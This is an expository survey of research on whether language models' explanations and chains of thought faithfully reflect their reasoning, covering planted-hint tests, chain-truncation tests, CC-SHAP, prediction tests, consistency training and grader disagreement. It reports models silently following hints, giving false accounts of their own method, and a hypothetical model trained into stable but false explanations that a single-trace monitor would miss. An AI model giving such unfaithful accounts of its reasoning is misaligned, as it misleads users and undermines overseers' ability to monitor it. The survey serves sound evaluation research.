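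Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, judge an explanation by whether it helps predict which edits to the prompt will change the model's behaviour. In their example, Gemma-3-27B explains some code and gives the wrong range for a function that produces random numbers. The function's two inputs are named "max" and "min", although the code doesn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. If these names misled the model, neutral names should fix the error. Renaming the inputs "a" and "b" reduced errors from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30.

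This test needs many runs of each prompt. With 30 responses to each version, the difference between two error rates can have a standard error of up to 13 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues therefore count an edit as changing the behaviour only if the error rate moves by at least 50 points, and as making no difference only if it moves by at most 15. They also leave out edits whose effects look arbitrary, such as renaming a character from Sarah to Anna.

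They apply the test to explanations written by a separate investigating model, but it works equally well for chains of thought. Their search on reasoning models found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible chain of thought. Passing the test still wouldn't prove that an explanation describes the model's computation. The explanation "the names misled it" predicts the effect of renaming the inputs, but gives no detail about what happened inside the network.

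### Close decisions

Similar reasoning for opposite answers can be faithful when the decision is close. Suppose someone is choosing between a flat near work and a brighter one. They pick the flat near work when its rent is £900, but the brighter one when that rent rises to £920. A faithful account of each choice would describe the commute and the light in nearly the same way. Only the sentence about the rent would change, and a similarity score for the whole text would probably not detect that.

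Some of the 71 flip pairs may be like this. The questions are about obscure subjects, so the model may have been almost equally likely to answer from the document or from its own memory. A slightly different instruction could then reverse the answer without changing the reasoning much. Even so, a good explanation would have to mention what led the model to one answer rather than the other.

Repeated runs can help identify close decisions. Claude's answers about the two films weren't close, because it said yes to one question in all 25 runs and to the other in 23 of 25. The study of flip pairs has only one response per model, question and condition, so it can't distinguish a close decision from a firm reversal. If each condition were repeated 30 times, a model that followed the document in 14 runs under one instruction and 17 under the other would hardly need a different explanation for each.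 But if the counts were 2 and 28, a trace that gave no reason for the change would omit the main cause of the answer.

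## Whether faithfulness tests measure anything beyond consistency

Since at least 2023, researchers have tested explanations by changing a prompt or a chain of thought and observing the new answer. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) argues that such tests can't establish faithfulness, because they only compare a model's outputs with each other. If this is right, a model whose outputs were always consistent would pass every such test, however badly its explanations described its computation.

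### Planting hints and damaging chains

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) planted biases in prompts for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the answer to every worked example was A. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the bias changed the model's answer and the explanation didn't mention the bias. Parcalabescu and Frank illustrate this with a model that is asked whether 3! is 3 or 6. Without a suggestion, it multiplies 1 × 2 × 3 and answers 6. When the user suggests 3, it writes "3! = 3" and answers 3, without mentioning the user's suggestion.

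In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) sampled 100 chains of thought from a 175-billion-parameter model for each question in eight multiple-choice datasets. They then altered the chains in four ways, without changing the questions.

| Change to the chain | Result that counts against the chain | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it off after each sentence | The answer is already the same as with the full chain | Large differences between collections |
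| Put a mistake in one sentence and let the model continue | The answer stays the same | Large differences between collections |
| Reword the beginning and let the model continue | Accuracy falls, which suggests that the exact wording carries hidden information | Hardly any change |
| Replace it with dots | Accuracy rises, which suggests that the model does useful work it doesn't write down | No rise |

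In one question, 30% of an imaginary people, the Huhulians, own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. In its original chain of thought, the model multiplied the two figures and concluded that 7.2% of Huhulians own at least four. Another model changed the 24% in this chain to 20%, and the first model continued from there and got 6%. That wasn't one of the options, and the model chose 4.67%. The new answer suggests that the model was using the chain.

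The first two experiments each produce a score between 0 and 1, roughly the share of altered chains that led to a different answer.

| Collection | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Score for cutting | Score for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
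| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

In Lanham and colleagues' tests, the model relied on its chains of thought for the logic questions, although they barely improved its accuracy. It relied on them very little for easy science questions, but it could answer 96% of those without a chain, so its answers had little room to change. The researchers acknowledge that a model can settle on an answer first and still write a faithful chain. They also acknowledge that they had no independent way to find out how the model really reasons, so they couldn't tell how much weight to give each test.

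### What a comparison of outputs can show

Parcalabescu and Frank object that in all of these tests, researchers change some text and compare the new output with the old, without examining the network itself. The answer and the explanation could come from separate parts of the network and still agree. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore call the tests measures of self-consistency, which they regard as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. They compare the tester to a police officer who questions a suspect for hours and finds no contradiction, perhaps only because the officer never asked the right question.

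There is good reason to distrust a pass on a faithfulness test, but a failure can show more than inconsistency. If a user's suggestion reliably changes a model's answer, the suggestion is one of the answer's causes, and an explanation that doesn't mention it is incomplete. We can establish this without examining the network's internals. Cutting a chain of thought short also gives evidence about the computation, because the chain is part of the model's input, but it doesn't show that the words mean the same to the model as to a reader.

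Parcalabescu and Frank also point out that a model may not recognise a planted bias, in which case we shouldn't expect its explanation to mention it. That may excuse the omission, but the explanation is still missing something that changed the answer.

The change in the answer has to be reliable. Suppose a model picks option A in 80% of runs and option B in the rest, whether or not the prompt contains a hint. One run with the hint and one without will give different answers 32% of the time. A researcher who made only this comparison would then attribute the difference to the hint and call the explanations unfaithful. When researchers cut chains short, they treat a changed answer as a sign of faithfulness, so the same random variation makes the explanations look more faithful. Repeating each version of the prompt and comparing how often each answer comes up would remove both errors.

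To show how much the tests disagree, Parcalabescu and Frank ran them on the same models and questions. The 11 open models were the base and chat versions of two Llama 2 models, two Falcon models and one Mistral model, plus the much older GPT-2. Each model answered 100 examples from each of five tasks. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, between 1% and 65% of the smaller Llama 2 base model's explanations passed, depending on the test.

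GPT-2 had even more extreme results on this task. It passed the tests with planted hints and reworded chains 100% of the time, and the tests with shortened chains, mistakes and dots 0% of the time. It hardly ever changed its answer, which counts as a pass in the first two tests and a failure in the other three. These scores therefore reflect how little the model responds to its prompt, and are almost no evidence about its explanations.

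The disagreement among the tests is weaker evidence in general. Lanham and colleagues designed their four tests to detect different faults. A chain can determine the answer while leaving out a hint, in which case it should pass one test and fail another.

### Comparing what influences the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure of their own, CC-SHAP. It compares how much each part of the prompt contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. They calculate the contributions as Shapley values, a way of dividing a result among everything that helped produce it. For token $j$ in a prompt of $n$ tokens, the value is

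$$\phi_j = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $S$ runs over every set of the other tokens, and $v(S)$ is the probability of the answer when the model sees only the tokens in $S$. The formula adds the tokens one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that token $j$ makes.

Suppose a prompt has two parts, a question and a hint. The probability of the model's answer is 0.2 with neither part, 0.4 with the question alone, 0.6 with the hint alone and 0.9 with both. The question adds 0.2 if it is added first and 0.3 if it is added second, so its value is the average, 0.25. The hint adds 0.4 or 0.5, so its value is 0.45. The two values sum to 0.7, which is the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.9. A real prompt has far too many sets of tokens to try them all, so Parcalabescu and Frank use a random sample.

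They then divide each value by the sum of the absolute values, which gives 0.36 for the question and 0.64 for the hint. They do the same for each token of the explanation and average the results. Suppose the explanation depends mostly on the question, with averages of 0.9 for the question and 0.1 for the hint. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity between the two lists, (0.36, 0.64) and (0.9, 0.1), which is 0.58. It would be 1 if the question and the hint contributed in the same proportions to the answer and the explanation, and it can fall as low as −1.

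A model's average score on a task ranged from −0.37 to 0.35, and the chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral usually scored higher than the base versions. GPT-2 had the highest score, for its chains of thought on the task of picking which of two statements defies common sense, but its accuracy with those chains was 49%, no better than guessing.

The existing test that agreed best with CC-SHAP inserts words into the question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions them. Its correlation with CC-SHAP averaged about 0.07 across the 55 combinations of model and task. The correlation reached 0.1 in 23 of them, whereas chance alone would produce about 9 with 100 examples per combination. The two measures are therefore weakly related, although noise in both may be hiding a stronger relation.

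Parcalabescu and Frank repeated all the tests three times on the common-sense task with seven of the models. The results of the existing tests varied considerably from run to run. They attribute this to changes in the generated text, because some tests depend on whether the explanation contains a certain word, and others depend on the final answer, which changes with the chain. CC-SHAP varied very little because the contributions it measures stayed almost the same even when the model wrote a different explanation.

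A test can give similar scores from run to run and still have low reliability if the models it compares also score close together. On this task, the models' average CC-SHAP scores for explanations written after the answer ranged only from −0.09 to 0.12, while pass rates on one of the other tests ranged from 0% to 100%. CC-SHAP could therefore vary less between runs than that test and still be worse at telling models apart. An intraclass correlation for each test would show whether it is.

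A bigger concern is that if the score stays stable while the explanation changes from run to run, the score can't depend much on what the explanation claims. Suppose a model writes, "I saw your suggestion but ignored it." If the user's suggestion strongly influenced both this sentence and the answer, CC-SHAP could be high even though the sentence is false. Similarly, when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the two numbers presumably mattered most both to its answer and to its incorrect explanation that it had carried the one.

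Parcalabescu and Frank accept that CC-SHAP measures self-consistency too, and claim only that it comes closer to the model's inner workings. Even this is debatable, because they calculate how much each part of the prompt contributes by hiding parts of it and recording the probability of an output. CC-SHAP gives more detail than a pass or fail result, but it still compares outputs with outputs.

### Predicting what the model will do

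If a reader understands why a model made one decision, they should be better at predicting its decision in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) use this as their test of faithfulness in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, short descriptions of cases from seven datasets. One task was to decide whether a patient had heart disease, and another was to choose whom a self-driving car should hit. For each case, the model gave an answer and an explanation.

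Five other models then predicted the first model's answer to a second case, which in most datasets differed from the first in at most two features. They made one prediction after seeing only the first case and its answer, and another after also seeing the explanation. If $A_0$ is their accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ their accuracy with it, the normalised gain is

$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

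If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for instance, the explanation has removed 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 33%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain was between 11.0% and 36.5% for every model. The results were similar for chains of thought. The gain varied a lot between datasets, from an average of 6.0% on the self-driving car task to 42.8% on a diabetes task.

In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that the numbers were equal, so it would avoid taking action. When the men and women changed places, it swerved and killed the men again.

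Randomness in the answers also limits the gain, because nobody can consistently predict an answer that changes from run to run. Mayne, Kang and colleagues estimated this limit for two models by running them many times. A perfect predictor could have reached a gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B, while the actual gains were 35.6% and 34.9%, or about 46% and 38% of what was possible. Part of Qwen's shortfall comes from its less predictable answers, so the similar raw gains don't show that the two models explain themselves equally well.

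A plausible explanation might help with prediction even if it had nothing to do with the model's own reasoning. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This is evidence that a model's explanations contain information about that model that an outsider's don't. But the substitutes still produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit could come from a sensible account of how such cases are usually decided, which any capable model can supply.

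That doesn't make the explanations false, since different models may decide these cases in similar ways, but it means a 35% gain doesn't measure how much a model reports about its own computation. Like the other tests, this one compares outputs, so Parcalabescu and Frank's objection applies equally to it. Its advantage is that it measures something users need, regardless of how the explanation relates to the network.

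### Asking where the answer would change

Another way to test a model's self-knowledge is to ask it what would have changed its answer. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), seven models predicted incomes, house prices and heart disease from two to four features. After each prediction, the researchers asked the model to edit the case so that the model would make the opposite prediction. They then gave the edited case to the same model in a new conversation.

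Each dataset contained every combination of its features, between 1,600 and 1,936 cases, so the researchers could collect a model's prediction for every case and find the smallest edit that would reverse that prediction.

With no further instructions, the models usually proposed edits that worked but were much larger than necessary. The edits from OpenAI's o3 always reversed its prediction, but they overshot by an average of 16% to 50% of the greatest possible distance between two cases, depending on the dataset. When o3 had to turn a cheap house into an expensive one, it often chose the largest house available, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, which shows only that it classifies large houses as expensive.

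The researchers then asked for the smallest edit that would reverse the prediction, and the models' edits were often too small. On the income task, the share that succeeded fell from an average of 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, only about 15% of the answers were the smallest edit that worked.

If a model's predictions near the boundary change from run to run, even perfect self-knowledge wouldn't produce the right edit. To test whether this explained the failures, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B repeat the income predictions with 50 different wordings of the prompt, at a temperature of 1. The predictions changed only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the edits that had originally failed also failed under all 50 wordings. Unstable predictions can therefore explain at most a small part of this model's failures. The test covers one model and the simplest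 of the three tasks, so the effect could be larger elsewhere.

Another possible cause of the failures is that the model wasn't trying to predict its own answer. In 30 chains of thought that the researchers read, DeepSeek-R1 70B never explicitly did so, and it often treated the decision as some other model's. But instructing it to predict its own behaviour step by step raised the share of successful edits only from 21% to 23%.

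These results are compatible with the finding that free-form explanations improve predictions of a model's answers. An explanation that mentions high blood pressure can help a reader guess how the model will judge a similar patient, even if it doesn't give the exact reading at which the model's answer would change. The edits are more specific claims, and a failed edit shows that the claim is false without any evidence from inside the network.

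### Training models to agree with themselves

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat consistency as a goal in its own right and propose training models for it. They define a function $\phi$ that scores a set of prompts and responses, for instance 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they aren't. Training then maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual objective, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts. For chains of thought, the trainer would change whatever the chain described as decisive and reward the model if its new answer fitted that description.

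Whether consistency training makes explanations more faithful depends on what it rewards. Suppose a model decides loan applications by postcode but always says it decided by income. In 95% of real applications, the two lead to the same decision. If the trainer rewards the model only for giving the same explanation when an application is reworded, this model gets a perfect score. If the explanation has to predict decisions on real applications, it succeeds about 95% of the time. The error becomes obvious only when the trainer changes an applicant's income and keeps the postcode the same.

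Penalising the model for such cases could lead it to mention the postcode, which would be an improvement. It could also lead the model to start using income, which would make the explanation true by changing the behaviour. But poor applicants with expensive addresses are unusual, so the model might learn to use income only for them and go on using the postcode for everyone else. Its explanations would then be stable and pass the tests used in training, but be false for most real applicants.

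Pres and colleagues recognise much of this danger. They note that a model could avoid contradictions by giving only cautious, unhelpful answers, so they keep the usual objective in the formula. They also accept that consistent behaviour and explanations don't guarantee honesty, and they cite an experiment by Africa and Mani in which consistency training could make models more inclined to agree with users. They reply that a false account becomes harder to maintain as the range of tests grows. This is plausible, but they don't test how wide the range would have to be. A fair evaluation would at least need to include kinds of edits that were absent from the model's training.

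More tests of behaviour would still not settle every question about the computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it adds by carrying the one would predict the right answer to every sum. Training could also make the model repeat that explanation consistently, but it would still not describe the method the model uses.

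## Whether a hint is mentioned: variation between samples and between graders

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied Turpin and colleagues' planted-hint test to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. These percentages depend partly on which trace the model happened to write and on who graded that trace.

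In this kind of experiment, researchers ask each question without a hint, then again with a hint that points to a different answer. They keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. A grader, usually another language model, reads the trace in each case and decides whether it acknowledges the hint. The mention rate is the share of traces that do. Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given before, and information from an unethical source.

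*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) gives an example from QwQ-32B-Preview. The question is which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. The model correctly picks the Mississippian culture without a hint, but picks Hohokam when given a note that a Stanford professor thinks that is the answer. In one response, the model writes that Mississippian seems the best fit but that it should respect the professor's choice. In another, it writes that the Hohokam were associated with the temple mounds and does not mention the professor.

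Some of the switches to the hinted option that researchers count are accidents. Chua and Evans found that models changed their answers 1% to 5% of the time because of randomness or small changes to the prompt, compared with about 10% to 30% when they added a hint. Accidental changes count only if they land on the hinted option, so the hint should have caused most of the counted switches. But when a hint is weak, accidents could be a noticeable share.

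### One trace per question

Chua and Evans also sampled ten responses to the same hinted question, looking for two that gave the same answer, one that mentioned the hint and one that didn't. They used these pairs to test which response GPT-4o would rate higher. Excluding ties, it gave the higher rating to the response that didn't mention the hint in 63% to 71% of comparisons, depending on the model that wrote the responses. The pairs show that a model can mention a hint in one run and omit it in another, even when the question and the answer stay the same.

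It therefore makes more sense to give each question a probability that a trace will mention the hint than to sort questions into "mentioned" and "not mentioned". A single trace is one random outcome with that probability, and the mention rate over many questions estimates the average probability. With 100 kept cases, a rate of 39% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

The average also doesn't show how the probability of a mention varies between questions. A model with a 39% rate might always mention the hint on 39% of questions and never on the others, or it might have a 39% chance of mentioning it on every question. One trace per question can't distinguish these two cases. With five traces per question, the second model would mention the hint at least once on 92% of questions, while the first would still mention it on only 39%.

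In *Lie to Me*, Young ran each hinted prompt once, at temperature zero. The resulting mention rate is for greedy decoding and may differ from the rate in traces a user would get at a higher temperature.

### At least one mention in several traces

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, sampled many traces per question and asked how likely a set of $k$ traces is to include at least one that mentions the hint. They call this probability faithful@k. If $n$ of the traces for a question end in the hinted answer and $c$ of those mention the hint, the estimate is

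$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose $k$ traces from all $n$, and the numerator is the number of ways to choose $k$ from those that don't mention the hint. Suppose 10 traces end in the hinted answer and 2 of them mention the hint. There are 252 ways to choose five traces from the ten, and 56 of these contain no mention. Faithful@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or 78%, although the mention rate is 20%.

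| Traces chosen ($k$) | Chance of at least one mention |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 38% |
| 5 | 78% |
| 8 | 98% |
| 9 | 100% |

With so few traces, a single trace can change the estimate substantially. If one of the ten traces had mentioned the hint instead of two, faithful@5 would be 50%, and with three it would be 92%. Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 traces per question and left out questions where fewer than 32 traces ended in the hinted answer.

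The researchers used three kinds of hint: a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer hidden in metadata, and black squares that marked the right option in worked examples and the hinted option in the question. With greedy decoding, at least 80% of the kept traces from three small models didn't mention the hint. Repeated sampling made mentions of the professor's opinion much more common. Faithful@16 was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B but below 50% for two small Llama models. For the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, the figure passed 80% by 32 traces. With more traces, mentions of the metadata increased only slightly, and mentions of the black squares hardly at all, except for Qwen-3-32B and, on one set of questions, one of the small Llama models.

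Zaman and Srivastava attribute many of these omissions to compression, and so consider those traces incomplete but not unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over a large network, so any short text about it has to leave something out. If a trace omits the hint for this reason, another trace may include it, whereas sampling more traces won't reveal it if the model can't or won't report the hint.

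Zaman and Srivastava recognise another possibility, that the model is faithful only occasionally and faithful@k picks out those runs. They argue against it partly because the score rises steadily with $k$ and at different speeds for different hints. Neither point does much to separate the two explanations. The formula makes the score rise with $k$ whenever there is at least one trace with a mention and one without, and different mention rates produce different speeds. With greedy decoding, Gemma mentioned the professor in about 18% of its kept traces and the metadata in about 0.5%. If each new trace had those chances of a mention, faithful@16 would be about 96% for the professor and 8% for the metadata, which is roughly the pattern they report.

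Grader errors may also have raised the scores. Zaman and Srivastava checked the grader, a small model called gpt-oss-20b, against their own labels for 100 traces. Their accuracy figures imply that 16 of the traces acknowledged the hint. The grader found 5 of these and wrongly flagged 9 others. They consider false mentions less worrying than missed ones, which is reasonable for their analyses of silent traces. But under faithful@k, one false mention among $k$ traces is enough to count as acknowledging the hint. If the grader wrongly flagged 11% of silent traces at random, as it did in this check, a model that never mentioned the hint would still have a faithful@16 of about 84%. The nearly flat results for the black squares show that errors can't have been this frequent for every hint, but errors may explain part of the rise for the professor.

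The better evidence for compression comes from a separate experiment, where chains of thought that didn't mention the hint still carried some of its effect to the answer.

Even if the claim about compression is right, other samples don't help a reader who has only one trace. If 20% of traces mention the hint, they have an 80% chance of getting one that doesn't, with no sign that anything is missing. A safety monitor that checks each trace once is in the same position. Faithful@k is more relevant to an investigator who can rerun the prompt and read all the results. If one trace in five mentions a professor, the investigator can remove the professor from the prompt and see whether the answer changes.

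### Three graders

A companion paper by Young, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), applies different graders to the same 10,276 traces. The traces come from 12 open-weight models, and in every trace the model had switched to the hinted answer.

| Grader | Method | Traces that acknowledge the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Word search | Looks for 38 patterns, such as "professor suggested" | 74.4% |
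| Combined | Runs the word search, then has three language models vote on the traces where it found nothing | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Judges whether the hint was a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

The figure for the word search is uncertain because Young's results for each kind of hint imply an overall rate of about 82%. The other two figures match their breakdowns.

The combined grader and Claude Sonnet 4 disagreed far more about some hints than others:

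| Hint | Combined | Claude Sonnet 4 | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% | 56.5% | 0.06 |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% | 50.9% | 0.11 |
| An answer in the metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 70.7% | 0.36 |
| The answer an automated grading system expects | 80.6% | 77.7% | 80.8% | 0.42 |
| An answer from unauthorised access to the key | 88.4% | 79.4% | 82.3% | 0.35 |

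Cohen's kappa, in the last column, measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Two graders who each found a mention in 95% of traces would agree about 90% of the time even if they never read them. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the expert's opinion, the verdicts on the 2,034 traces were:

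| | Claude Sonnet 4: acknowledged | Claude Sonnet 4: not acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| **Combined: acknowledged** | 1,095 | 883 |
| **Combined: not acknowledged** | 2 | 54 |

The graders agreed on 1,149 traces, or 56.5%. By chance, they would agree on 53.7% (0.973 × 0.539 for both finding an acknowledgement, plus 0.027 × 0.461 for neither finding one). Kappa is therefore (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537), or 0.06.

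The low kappa reflects the gap between the graders' standards rather than almost random sorting. Claude Sonnet 4 was much stricter, so nearly all the disagreement in the table is in one direction. It found an acknowledgement in only two traces where the combined grader had found none. Given how many traces each grader accepted, kappa couldn't have been higher than about 0.064. The low value is therefore little evidence of whether the graders would rank the traces similarly.

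Kappa is still more informative than raw agreement. The grader that Zaman and Srivastava used agreed with their own labels on 80% of traces, but a grader that never found an acknowledgement would have agreed on 84%. The kappa implied by their figures is only about 0.22.

### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

Young attributes the disagreement to two meanings of "acknowledge". A trace can mention the hint, or it can present it as a reason for the answer. In Young's example, a model writes that the professor suggested B and that it also arrives at B after careful analysis of the chemistry. The word search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't, because the trace presents the analysis as the reason and the professor's opinion as a coincidence.

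Both verdicts are useful, but for different purposes. The mention is enough for a reader who wants to know that the prompt contained a professor's opinion. But a reader who wants to know why the model chose B may be misled more by this trace than by one that didn't mention the hint. The trace claims that the model reached B independently, which is probably false because the model had chosen something else before it saw the hint.

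Claude Sonnet 4 counted more mentions than the word search only for metadata hints. In another of Young's examples, a model writes that D seems most consistent with "the expected format". The word search finds no match, while Claude Sonnet 4 takes the phrase as an indirect reference to the hint. This reading seems loose, because a model could write the same phrase without having noticed any metadata.

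The two meanings may not explain the whole gap. In *Lie to Me*, Young reports that the panel of three models and Claude Sonnet 4 received the same instructions, including the question of whether the hint was "load-bearing". But the panel saw only the traces that the word search had not accepted. When the hint was an expert's opinion, the word search alone accepted 96.8% of traces, so the panel had almost no influence on the result. Having the panel grade every trace would show how much language models disagree when they apply the same definition.

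People can agree closely on a similar task if the categories are clear. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, three people sorted 500 explanations by whether they disclosed an influence on the model, and their average kappa was 0.87. A language model matched the majority's label for 93.6% of the explanations. Most disagreements concerned vague references, such as a model writing that it "had some concerns" about including an item. Young has no human labels for comparison, so nobody knows which of Young's three graders would agree most with human readers.

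The rate also depends on which text the grader reads. In *Lie to Me*, a keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, it found the hint in 93.0% of the traces and none of the answers. Young describes the gap as suppression, but final answers are usually short, and a model may leave out the hint along with most of its other reasoning.

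### Which model looks more faithful

If a strict grader lowered every model's rate by the same amount, researchers could still compare models. In early tests by Chua and Evans, rewording the grader's instructions changed the rates but affected all the models similarly. Young found that changing the grader affected models less evenly. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the combined grader, with 98.9%, but seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth, with 71.9%, to third, with 81.0%. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90.

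This matters for researchers who use mention rates to test other measures. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) had four language models grade traces from two reasoning models. The traces acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of the kept cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Jia and colleagues used the resulting ranking to check several automatic measures of faithfulness, and judged one unreliable partly because it ranked the two models in the opposite order.

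A change of grader could reverse even a 35-point difference, because in Young's data one such change moved the difference between two models by 40 points. Using four graders makes a reversal less likely but doesn't rule it out, since all four were models from OpenAI or Anthropic and may apply similar criteria for what counts as an acknowledgement.

Young recommends that researchers describe their grader in full, including its instructions, apply at least two graders to the same traces, and report the range of results. Young also warns against comparing rates across papers that use different graders. DeepSeek-R1's rate, for example, is 39% in Chen and colleagues' study, 59% for the professor's opinion in Chua and Evans's, and 74.8% or 94.8% in Young's. Differences between graders can't account for all of this spread, since Young's hints were more explicit than Chen and colleagues' and the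 model may have changed between studies.

Saying that a model acknowledges hints "between 70% and 83% of the time" suggests uncertainty about a single quantity, but part of that range comes from measuring two, mention of the hint and reliance on it. Under Li and Ni's rule, the definition of an acknowledgement is a protocol, so mention and reliance each need their own rate. Graders who apply the same definition are replicates, so the range across them does express uncertainty.

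### Dividing up the noise

Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, helps a researcher with a limited budget decide whether to collect more traces or use more graders. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) explains that the theory divides the variance of scores among sources such as raters, tasks and occasions, then predicts how reliable other designs would be.

Suppose a researcher wants to know on which questions a model tends to acknowledge a hint. Each grader gives each trace a 1 if it acknowledges the hint and a 0 if it doesn't. In this invented example, the variance has three parts:

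| Source | Variance | How to reduce its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real differences between questions | 0.09 | Not noise |
| Differences between samples for the same question | 0.10 | More samples |
| Graders' disagreement about particular questions | 0.03 | More graders |

The third part is large when, for instance, one grader finds more acknowledgements in chemistry questions and another finds more in history questions. With $n_s$ samples per question and $n_g$ graders who all read every sample, the reliability of a question's average score is again the real variance divided by the total:

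$$\rho = \frac{0.09}{0.09 + 0.10/n_s + 0.03/n_g}$$

| Samples per question | Graders | Verdicts per question | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.64 |
| 25 | 1 | 25 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 0.75 |

Five samples and three graders give a slightly more reliable score than 25 samples and one grader, with a fifth of the traces and fewer verdicts. With a single grader, reliability would not exceed 0.75 however many samples were used, because more samples don't reduce the graders' disagreement about questions. A fuller calculation would also include disagreement about individual traces, whose effect shrinks with more samples or more graders.

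To use the formula, the researcher must first estimate the three variances in a study with several samples and several graders for each question. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) estimates variances this way for essays, using the scores that two human raters and seven AI raters gave 30 writers, and then uses them to predict the reliability of other designs.

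Taking several samples per question matters most at this stage. If the researcher collected one trace per question and had many graders read it, chance differences between traces would look like real differences between questions. The estimated reliability of a single verdict would be (0.09 + 0.10) / 0.22, or 0.86, when the true figure is 0.41. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes a similar point about benchmarks, noting that a study's noise can't be calculated from one run per item, and uses three runs.

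*Ask Which, Not How Good* applies the theory to comparing AI systems rather than questions. The important disagreement is then between graders about particular systems, as with Qwen3.5-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B. Only adding graders, not questions, reduces it. Young's 10,276 traces are therefore plenty to estimate the rate each grader would report, but two graders are very few for deciding which model acknowledges hints more often.

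The formula for $\rho$ leaves out uniform leniency. A grader who raised every question's score by 10 points would leave the differences between questions unchanged, so the reliability would stay the same. That is appropriate for ranking questions, but not for reporting a mention rate, which would be 10 points too high regardless of the number of questions and samples. If graders' overall leniency had a standard deviation of 10 points, averaging three graders would reduce it to about 6. In Young's data, though, leniency varied widely by type of hint. The combined grader's rate was 43 points above Claude Sonnet 4's for an expert's opinion, 3 points above for the automated grading system, and nearly 10 points below for metadata, so subtracting a single constant wouldn't make the two graders agree.

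## Studying many chains of thought instead of one

Extra samples make an average such as a mention rate more stable. They can also help identify which sentences in a chain of thought change what the model does next. Macar and colleagues use them for this purpose and argue that a single chain isn't enough. Suppose a model screening job applicants writes that a candidate seems too senior, then rejects him. The remark may have caused the rejection, or the model may have been about to reject him anyway. To tell which, a reader would need to know how the chain would have ended if the model had written something else at that point.

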